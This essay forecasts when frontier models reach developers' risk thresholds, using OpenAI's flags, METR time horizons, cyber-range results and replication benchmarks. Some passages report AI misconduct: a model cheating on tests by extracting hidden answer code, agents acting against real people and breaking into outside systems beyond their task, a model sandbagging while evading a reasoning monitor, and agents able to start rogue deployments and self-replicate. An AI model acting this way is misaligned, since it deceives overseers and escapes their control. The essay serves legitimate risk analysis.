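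Thresholds might be evenly spaced if a developer defined them as successive points on one scale of ability. OpenAI based its thresholds on routes to severe harm and had no reason to space them evenly. A long record of similar gaps would also justify assuming even spacing, even without a theory to explain it. OpenAI's present framework can't provide that record, because it has only three domains and OpenAI has now flagged all of them at High.

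### Which lag to use

So far the comparison has been between High in biology and High in cybersecurity. This is a natural choice because all three flags then concern the same level at the same company, but other comparisons are possible. The table below shows the date each would have given for the AI self-improvement flag. The second row adds its lag to 7 August 2026, the date of the precautionary Critical flag, and the other rows add theirs to 5 February.

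| Lag used as the yardstick | Length | Forecast for the AI self-improvement flag | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology High to cybersecurity High | 203 days | 27 August 2026 | 82 days early |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity High to Critical (precautionary dates) | 183 days | 6 February 2027 | 81 days late |
| Anthropic, biological safeguards to restricted access for Mythos | 314 to 343 days, depending on the day in April 2026 | 16 December 2026 to 14 January 2027 | 29 to 58 days late |
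| Google DeepMind, biology alert to cyberattack alert | Minus 1 to 2 months | December 2025 or early January 2026 | 10 to 11 months early |

Anthropic's lag would have given the best forecast of OpenAI's flag. There was no reason to expect that, and it is probably luck, because when several estimates are compared with a single date, one of them is likely to come close. When OpenAI raised its cybersecurity flag, the date given by Google DeepMind's lag had already passed, and OpenAI said that day that its new model was below the AI self-improvement threshold. A forecaster working in February could not have used the lags in the two middle rows, because neither was complete until later in the year.

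The phrase "next threshold" is also ambiguous. The next flag OpenAI raised after February was for Critical cybersecurity. The forecast date of 27 August came 20 days after OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical and five days before it announced a finding. A prediction of "another flag after another 203 days" could therefore count as almost exactly right. The same arithmetic is 82 days off if "next threshold" is read differently, and the argument includes no definition of the term.

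That choice also affects later forecasts. Without the Critical flag, the gaps are 203 and 285 days and appear to be lengthening. With it, dated from 7 August, they are 203, 183 and 102 days and appear to be shortening. Including it also cuts the exponential rule's median wait for the next flag from 202 days to 127. Because counting one more flag reverses the apparent trend, we need better evidence to tell whether lags change as capability rises.

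Starting with biology and cybersecurity also introduces a selection effect. When OpenAI raised its biology flag in July 2025, two other High thresholds were still ahead, and either could have come first. The 203-day lag is the shorter of those two waits. Suppose that the waits from July 2025 were independent and exponentially distributed with the same rate. The shorter wait would then be half as long on average as either wait alone. After it ended, only one threshold would remain, so the second gap should typically be longer than the first.

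Under those assumptions, the chance that the second gap is at most *r* times the first is *r*/(2 + *r*), and the median second gap rises from 203 days to 406. The forecast made in February 2026 would have moved from August 2026 to March 2027. The actual gap of 285 days falls at the 41st percentile under this version and the 58th under the original. Both are close to the middle, so the backtest gives no basis for choosing between the two rules, even though their median forecasts are almost seven months apart.

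### One company's data, used twice

The calculations above treat OpenAI's two gaps as independent, but they aren't, because they share the cybersecurity flag. OpenAI also wrote all three thresholds and decides when to launch its models. If it releases major models at fairly regular intervals and raises its flags when it releases them, the gaps may look regular for reasons that have little to do with how hard the thresholds are to cross.

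If one such habit determined both gaps, the 90% range would stay as wide as it is for a single observation. Adding other companies would help less than the number of extra flags suggests. Their models improved over the same months, probably for many of the same reasons, so their flags would add few independent observations. Combining the records would also mix flags made against different thresholds.

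The 285-day gap can either test a rule based on the 203-day gap or help fit a new rule to both gaps, but a rule fitted to both has not yet been tested. The range from the two gaps, 13 days to 4.6 years, extends to July 2031 when counted from 17 November 2026. Only two of OpenAI's thresholds remain to test such a rule, Critical in biology and Critical in AI self-improvement. The second requires full automation of AI research, and it would be surprising if its distance from High matched the distance from biology to cybersecurity.

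## Growth in task length as a clock for later thresholds

Flags come months apart, and a flag in one domain doesn't show how far away the next threshold is. The time horizon helps with both problems because it expresses ability in hours of skilled human work and testers can measure it for each new model. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the best-known estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours and its doubling time at about 3.6 months. If we knew the time horizon a model needs to cross a given threshold, we could use these two figures to estimate when models will cross it.

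### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. The suite it used in the first half of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalyses METR's data, gives training a classifier and writing a specified function as examples. The longest tasks take a person about 30 hours.

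METR then times people on the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions as the models. Each task typically gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, a task with successful times of two and eight hours counts as a four-hour task. METR used an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks that had no valid human time, in some cases because too few people succeeded.

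Next, each model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* determines how much its success rate falls each time the task length doubles. The left side is zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is the length at which log<sub>2</sub> *t* = *α*/*β*. At 80% the left side is 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which log<sub>2</sub> *t* = (*α* − 1.39)/*β*.

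For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 25 minutes. Those two points determine the curve, which gives GPT-5 a success rate of about 86% on a 15-minute task and 26% on an eight-hour one.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates. A constant doubling time appears as a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis.

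A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task a model can do, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. METR times people who are new to each task, and compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

### Doubling times from seven months to 3.6

In early 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the 2024 doubling time higher, at 185 days (about six months), and the 2025 doubling time at 135 days. Few models set a new record in any one year, so one or two releases can change a single-year trend a lot.

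METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026, using a larger set of tasks and new testing software. It recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new values were within the old margins of error, but together the changes shortened the doubling time since 2024 by 18%, from 109 days to 89. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected its measurements.

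The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the January estimate and almost identical to the one that January's revision replaced. Progress is clearly faster than the original seven-month doubling time implied, but these estimates do not show that it sped up throughout 2026, or that it slowed down, since METR had changed its tasks again. A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, and one of 3.6 months multiplies it by ten.

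METR changed the tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. Most of the tasks behind its original trend took people eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, described even the enlarged January suite as "nearly saturated". A horizon is hard to estimate when a model succeeds at almost every task, because the 50% point then depends on the few it still fails. In May, METR began warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

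According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update brought in much longer tasks, judged by the time people would probably need for them, and some work with no single right answer. The 27-hour figure comes from the new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check. It excludes the work with no single right answer, where success is partly a matter of judgement and models are weaker.

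### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose that the best horizon is *H*<sub>0</sub> today and doubles every *D* months. After *t* months it will be *H*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*D*</sup>. If a threshold requires a horizon of *H*\*, setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H*\* / *H*<sub>0</sub>).

A work-month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times METR's 27 hours. Reaching that length takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months at the recent rate. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths and includes the original seven-month doubling time as a slower case.

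| Required horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Months if *D* = 3.6 | Months if *D* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week, 40 hours | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Work-month, 167 hours | 2.6 | 9.5 | 18 |
| Work-year, 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |
| Ten work-years, 20,000 hours | 9.5 | 34 | 67 |

If we count from METR's report of 20 November 2026, task length reaches a work-month in September 2027 and a work-year around the start of October 2028 at the faster rate. At the slower rate, it reaches them in June 2028 and July 2030. Strictly, the count should begin when the 27-hour model was released, which would move every date a little earlier.

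Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. But the formula needs a value for *H*\*, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not state their thresholds in hours.

Converting an AI research threshold into a task length requires judging what the staff do, how much of that work a model must do, and how often somebody may need to correct it. The mid-career research engineer in OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, for example, might fix a bug in an afternoon or spend a year building a training system. At the recent rate, the formula gives two months if the comparison is with a week's work and 22 months if it is with a year's work. Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, and Google DeepMind's higher one concerns the work of a whole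 team.

Each doubling of *H*\* adds one doubling time to the forecast, so a tenfold mistake shifts the forecast by about a year at the recent rate. A tenfold mistake in *H*<sub>0</sub> would matter as much, but testers can measure *H*<sub>0</sub>. The doubling time can matter even more for distant targets. Using seven months instead of 3.6 delays the forecast for a work-year by 21 months, whereas changing the target from a work-month to a work-year delays it by only 13 months at the recent rate. However, forecasters get new evidence about the doubling time with every major release, but about *H*\* only when a developer flags a threshold.

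One such flag now exists for AI research. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement three days before METR reported the 27-hour horizon. Pairing the two suggests that *H*\* for High is about three or four working days. This is a single observation, and METR may have measured a different model. A 50% horizon is also an imperfect measure, since GPT-6 Astra fixed 78% of the bugs in OpenAI's debugging test and still fell short of the indicative level for High. The Critical level in AI self-improvement has no flag to pair with a horizon, so any *H*\* for full automation is a guess.

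### Whether each doubling is an equal step

Hours of human work seem to give general capability the natural unit it otherwise lacks, but they help only if each doubling of task length adds about the same amount of difficulty. METR's curve is based on this assumption, which Nguyen and Fithian tested by replacing log<sub>2</sub> *t* in the equation with a flexible function that could bend to fit the data.

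The function was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The more flexible curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did.

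The flat stretch is mostly of historical interest, since it affected GPT-4-era models and the best models are now far beyond it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why new, longer tasks should keep the nearly straight relationship between length and difficulty. If difficulty hardly rises between 27 hours and a work-month, horizons could jump past a work-month with little real improvement in the models. If it rises steeply, horizons could stall even though the models keep improving at the same rate.

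Their analysis also gives each model an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, those scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons do. METR's trend may therefore be a good record of steady growth in software ability, with hours as a rough label. That supports using the doubling time to measure speed, but gives less support to treating the date when the trend reaches 2,000 hours as the date when models can do a year's work.

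### Errors in the starting point

Four human attempts are a small sample, but METR's standard analysis treats the task length estimated from them as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty through to the final estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another.

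A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves any date from the formula by only about four months at the recent rate. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47% and brings each date forward by one to two months.

ErnestScribbler says METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time itself. The measured times for long tasks would then be shorter than a typical professional would need, so METR would underestimate later models' horizons, and the real growth would be faster than it reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

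The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of growth at the recent rate. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, partly because METR more often had to guess how long its longest tasks would take humans.

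METR's new tasks are the obvious remedy, but measuring human times takes more work as tasks get longer. Timing two people on each of 50 work-month tasks would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of one person's work. Horizons of a month or more will probably have to rest on estimated human times, so the clock is likely to become less accurate at the task lengths that matter for full automation.

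Cheating is a further problem that better timing cannot solve. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR reported that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task if the shortcut had been closed.

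### What success half the time is worth

At its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR found this pattern when it tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

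This makes a 50% horizon more useful than it sounds for someone who can learn which tasks a model handles well. It also means that retrying the other tasks will often not help.

Some thresholds may still require higher reliability, which the formula can account for. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 2.5 doublings below its 50% horizon. If that distance stays the same and *D* is 3.6 months, models will reach any task length at 80% reliability about nine months after they reach it at 50%. They would then reach work-year tasks in 31 months instead of 22.

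Extrapolating GPT-5's fitted curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute, eight doublings below its 50% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. In reply to the general objection, METR says that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar and that it expects the same at higher levels. If so, requiring higher reliability delays the date without changing the doubling time.

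### Tidy tests and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic score, which few jobs have. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when judged on the whole result instead of by an automatic test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

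Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the difference using data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, METR-style horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, Naam estimates a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes).

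For the METR-style figures in this comparison, Naam used horizons converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, rather than METR's own measurements. The 26.7 hours is therefore a separate estimate from METR's 27. Critics have also raised the possibility that some real requests are impossible. This would especially affect an 80% horizon, because if more than a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any length.

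Defenders of the clock can accept a large gap between models' horizons on tests and in real work. If real work shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same and the formula needs only a lower starting point. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would be a serious correction because it delays every date by 18 months at the recent rate.

Naam disputes this too, reporting that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated trend. A widening gap would mean that the doubling time is longer for real work than for tests. Four months of data from one company can't settle the matter, since changes in what staff asked the models to do could produce the same pattern. But such internal data are more relevant than METR's tests to thresholds defined by effects on a developer's own research.

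### Horizons outside software

METR has also estimated horizons in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The available data were often less robust than its own, so METR used a method that works with less detailed results. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

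Under the formula, if two domains have the same doubling time *D* but one has a horizon *k* times shorter, the weaker domain reaches any given task length *D* × log<sub>2</sub> *k* later. At *D* = 3.6 months, a tenfold difference delays it by a year and a hundredfold difference by two. Differences this large could by themselves produce lags longer than any between OpenAI's flags, if the thresholds required tasks of similar length.

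Doubling times might differ as well. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these areas, and a computer can check the answers. That suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. Progress may have accelerated less on work that is harder to check, so the 3.6-month doubling time may be too short for it.

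The measure works poorly in some domains. In video understanding, METR found only a weak link between how long tasks take humans and how well AI does on them. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result by Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of work tasks. If longer tasks are not reliably harder for a model, its horizon is a poor guide to what it can do.

METR's headline figure pools cybersecurity with other technical tasks, so it does not measure cyberattack ability alone. Cybersecurity tasks have still affected the figure more than the word "software" suggests. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the 2025 version had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them capture-the-flag contests. The essay argues that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests, and that avoiding them for safety reasons would shorten it, which it suggests may have happened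 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This overlap makes the horizon a weaker check on predictions based on cybersecurity flags. A model trained to be better at hacking may both reach the High threshold sooner and score a longer horizon, so the two measures can agree without either giving independent evidence about AI research. Biology has the opposite problem of too little overlap, because a model could give a novice decisive help in a few short answers without completing any long task.

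## When autonomous operation follows

A cyberattack usually takes many steps, and a model that attacks without help has to carry out all of them. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds therefore already measure some autonomy, so a forecast that treats autonomous operation as the next step after cyberattacks counts some of the same progress twice.

### Three meanings of autonomy

Autonomous operation can mean finishing a long task unaided, which METR's time horizon measures. It can mean running a whole cyberattack unaided, from finding a way in to reaching the goal. It can also mean self-sustaining operation, in which an AI system keeps itself running, or copies itself to other computers, without human support.

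A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A model with a 27-hour horizon can do several days' worth of programming while a company pays for its computers and can switch it off at any time. A self-sustaining system would have to obtain its own computing power and keep people from shutting it down.

Some testers use the word "autonomy" even more broadly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs autonomy tests, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides into basic precursor skills, simplified self-replication and simplified AI research. A forecast for autonomy in AISI's sense would partly be a forecast for AI research automation, for which OpenAI has a separate threshold.

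### Why OpenAI has no flag for autonomy

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had a domain called model autonomy that covered both survival and AI research with one rating. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI rated the model Low in this domain because it did not sufficiently advance the ability of models to copy themselves out of the company's control, improve themselves or acquire resources. The test tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a cloud account.

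In April 2025 OpenAI split the domain into three. AI self-improvement received High and Critical levels. The other two parts became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting levels for them:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to cause a High-level threat such as a cyberattack.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm.

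OpenAI sets levels only where the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It judged that its accounts of how these two abilities would lead to severe harm were not yet mature enough.

OpenAI therefore has no threshold for either ability and cannot raise a flag. It lists making replication a full domain as a possible future response. Even then, a model might already have the ability before OpenAI wrote the threshold, so the date of the first flag would depend partly on when OpenAI wrote it. Anthropic's situation looks similar. According to Live in the Future, the company once treated self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, had downgraded it to a checkpoint by late 2024, and dropped it from those thresholds in February 2026.

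The closest thing to an official date is 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In the model's system card, OpenAI cited Astra's cyber capabilities and "ability to act autonomously" as the reason its framework required safeguards even for internal use. This statement covers only one model and specifies no level, and earlier models could also act autonomously to some degree.

### The overlap with the cybersecurity thresholds

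A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Such a model has long-range autonomy almost by definition, so the lag between reaching High and reaching autonomy would be close to zero, although OpenAI adds that long-range autonomy may also require deceiving people. A model can also reach High by automating the discovery and use of software flaws. This requires less autonomy because a person could still plan the attack and assemble its parts.

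The Critical level allows less human help than the High level, because both of its conditions require the model to work alone. A model with expert hacking skill that needed a person to redirect it every hour would meet neither. The 210 days between OpenAI's High and Critical ratings in cybersecurity therefore include some growth in both autonomy and hacking skill. The tests behind the Critical rating give some indication of how much each grew.

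### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI relied heavily on two long tests against real, widely used software. Its specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, and let it direct up to 64 helper agents. In the operating-system test, Astra found several unknown flaws and used one to gain full control of the machine within 12 hours. In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser and run its own commands on the computer. The specialists then realised that this version lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

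A strict reader could count that request as human intervention, because people noticed the problem and set a new goal. But they did not suggest how to reach it, and OpenAI described no such request in the operating-system test.

The 41 hours in the browser test are elapsed time, so they are not comparable with METR's 27 hours of skilled human work. If all 64 helpers had worked throughout, their total would be more than 2,600 hours.

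*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation. It was written by Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models. On real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, called Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

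This last result fits poorly with OpenAI's conclusion that Astra can attack many hardened systems. In one of Irregular's challenges, Astra took control of part of a browser, but Irregular had switched off the barrier that normally confines such an attack. The two sets of results are compatible if Astra can beat the strongest defences only when it has the source code, dozens of helpers and about a day to run.

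Irregular also ran short, well-defined tasks and long scenarios in which the model had to plan and complete an attack, adapting to setbacks.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks, simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
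| Short tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Sol was already good at most of the short tasks but usually failed when it had to carry out a whole attack. If a long scenario consists of ten steps that must all succeed, and each is equally likely to, then Sol's 27% success rate corresponds to about 88% per step, and Astra's 59% to about 95%. This modest gain in reliability at each step more than doubles the rate of complete attacks. This suggests that Sol was limited more by difficulty sustaining a long operation than by a lack of basic skills.

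Hacking skill grew as well. Astra found flaws in real systems that Sol had missed, and the short tasks may understate the improvement because Sol already scored near the maximum on them. Irregular's results therefore support explaining the 210 days by growth in both skill and autonomy, but they don't show how many days to attribute to each.

### Whole attacks on a simulated network

AISI has since tested complete attacks more directly by building simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and asking a model to break in and reach a goal. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far. This range has stronger security, and AISI did not plant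 a route through it.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

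Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. A model that succeeded 75% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of doing this. The streak is weaker evidence about other networks, because models tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others.

The result also fills a gap in OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests mainly address the first route to Critical, which concerns unknown flaws in hardened systems. Zero Energy is closer to the second route, in which a model is given a general goal and works out its own way through a defended target.

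AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same performance from the released versions. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of defenders matters more for autonomy because a real attacker has to avoid discovery throughout the operation. Evasion was also the one short-task skill in Irregular's tests where Astra barely improved on Sol.

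### Copying and survival

Self-sustaining operation requires abilities that a break-in does not. *RepliBench*, a benchmark that AISI uses to test them, divides replication into obtaining resources, stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying the model onto new computers and keeping it running there for a long time. It has 86 tasks, which test these parts separately. The five models in the original study could rent cloud computers and steal weights protected by simple security, but they struggled to pass financial and cloud companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

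In AISI's results for the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were still strongest at obtaining computing power and money and weakest at copying themselves and keeping their access. Those results are more than a year old and come from simplified settings, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible. AISI designed the benchmark mainly to rule out replication, reasoning that a model that fails some of the parts probably cannot replicate. A model that passes every part might still fail to combine them.

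In May 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could carry out the whole sequence of breaking into a computer through a flaw in a web application, finding login details, and installing and starting a copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Two smaller Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 6% to 33% of attempts. A successful copy could repeat the process on another computer.

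Opus and GPT-5.4 installed Qwen's weights instead of their own, which are on their developers' protected systems. A new copy would have Qwen's skills, so the 81% success rate applies only to the first step and would fall to Qwen's level after that. The number of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one other on average. At a 33% success rate, a copy would have to attack at least four equally weak computers, and at 6% it would have to attack at least 17. Both figures assume that a copy tries each computer once and that nobody removes any copies.

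The researchers had also deliberately made the target computers vulnerable, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes. The test shows that an agent can complete the whole sequence, which tests of separate parts could not show. But the weights were freely available, and the test ended once the copy was running, so it did not cover long-term survival, which models struggled with most in RepliBench.

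OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation covers only severe harm that a model causes without using abilities from the other domains. The kind of replication Palisade tested relies on hacking, so OpenAI could treat it as a cybersecurity matter and still have no date for autonomous replication itself.

An AI agent working inside an AI developer would not need to steal anything, because the model already runs on the company's computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their best internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust.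 In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR adds that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, and some later results support this. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a set of questions and to hide this from a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also broke through 10 of 22 software barriers similar to some that OpenAI uses internally, while Sol broke through one. OpenAI notes that its own systems have further layers of protection behind such barriers.

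More reassuringly, when OpenAI asked Astra to work secretly on hard mathematics during a programming task, a monitor with access to everything the model did always noticed. OpenAI had also instructed the model to evade its monitors in these tests, so they measure ability rather than inclination. Neither result shows that a group of agents could survive for weeks while people were looking for them. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026, which would provide the most direct evidence of whether the limit it found still holds.

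### Unplanned actions in outside systems

Some of the evidence for unaided operation comes from accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In August, AISI reported an incident of its own. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI's agents "took sustained action against real people" beyond what their task allowed, and that this was one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

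These incidents partly weaken the objection that simulated networks are too tidy, because the agents took many steps in real systems that nobody had prepared for them. They are weaker evidence of self-sustaining operation, since AISI had given its agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools, and only a few runs went wrong.

A count of incidents would be a poor measure of growth in autonomy, because it also depends on what models are inclined to do and how well developers contain them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a simulated test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while the more capable Astra never did.

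### What a lag can say about each ability

Running a whole cyberattack unaided arrived with the cybersecurity thresholds, or before them. Let *K* be the date when models first had enough hacking skill for Critical, and *A* the date when they could first work independently enough. A model needs both, so

date of the Critical crossing = the later of *K* and *A*.

If OpenAI's later finding was right, the crossing came before OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical. *A* is therefore no later than that date, 183 days after the High flag. The Hugging Face break-in could move the limit earlier. It was public by 25 July and did not involve Astra, so if it took as much independence as Critical requires, some other model had reached that point within 170 days of the flag.

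The lag from High in cybersecurity to this kind of autonomy has no matching lower limit. If hacking skill arrived last, models may have been independent enough before February 2026, and the lag would be negative. Adding 203 days to Astra's release date would be a clear mistake, because it would predict unaided cyberattack for late March 2027, months after Astra carried one out in AISI's range.

The ability to finish long tasks unaided develops gradually, so it has no single arrival date. Growth in task length is a better guide to it than any lag between flags, and can be used to estimate roughly how much progress occurs during a lag. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would double about one and a half times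 in the 210 days from High to Critical, making tasks 2.8 times as long. AISI's estimate three months earlier was eight months per doubling, which would make tasks only 1.8 times as long over the same period. Both figures may be too low, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above both trends.

Published evidence suggests that AI models cannot yet sustain their own operation, and the lag between biology and cybersecurity can't be used to predict when they will. A model needs all four of the abilities in RepliBench, so the date depends on whichever comes last. Better hacking should help models steal weights and copy themselves onto other people's computers sooner. It helps less with passing identity checks, paying bills or surviving a determined search, and long-term survival was among the weakest areas in 2025. Forecasters could track long-term survival directly if AISI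 published RepliBench scores for successive models and the score at which it would stop ruling out replication.

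## When automated AI research follows

Unlike autonomous operation, AI research automation has a written threshold at all three developers, and each has published a judgement of its own models. OpenAI decided in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold. Anthropic decided in April that its best model at the time had not reached the company's threshold. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress.

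These judgements are hard to compare because developers mostly test what a model can do, while the thresholds largely concern how much using it speeds up research. A model can get much better at research tasks but speed up research only a little.

### The tests behind OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September with the same five tests of AI self-improvement:

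| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Share of 41 bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write kernels (the low-level programs that run a chip's calculations) for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed against a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on one graphics processor | Share of the baseline training time saved |
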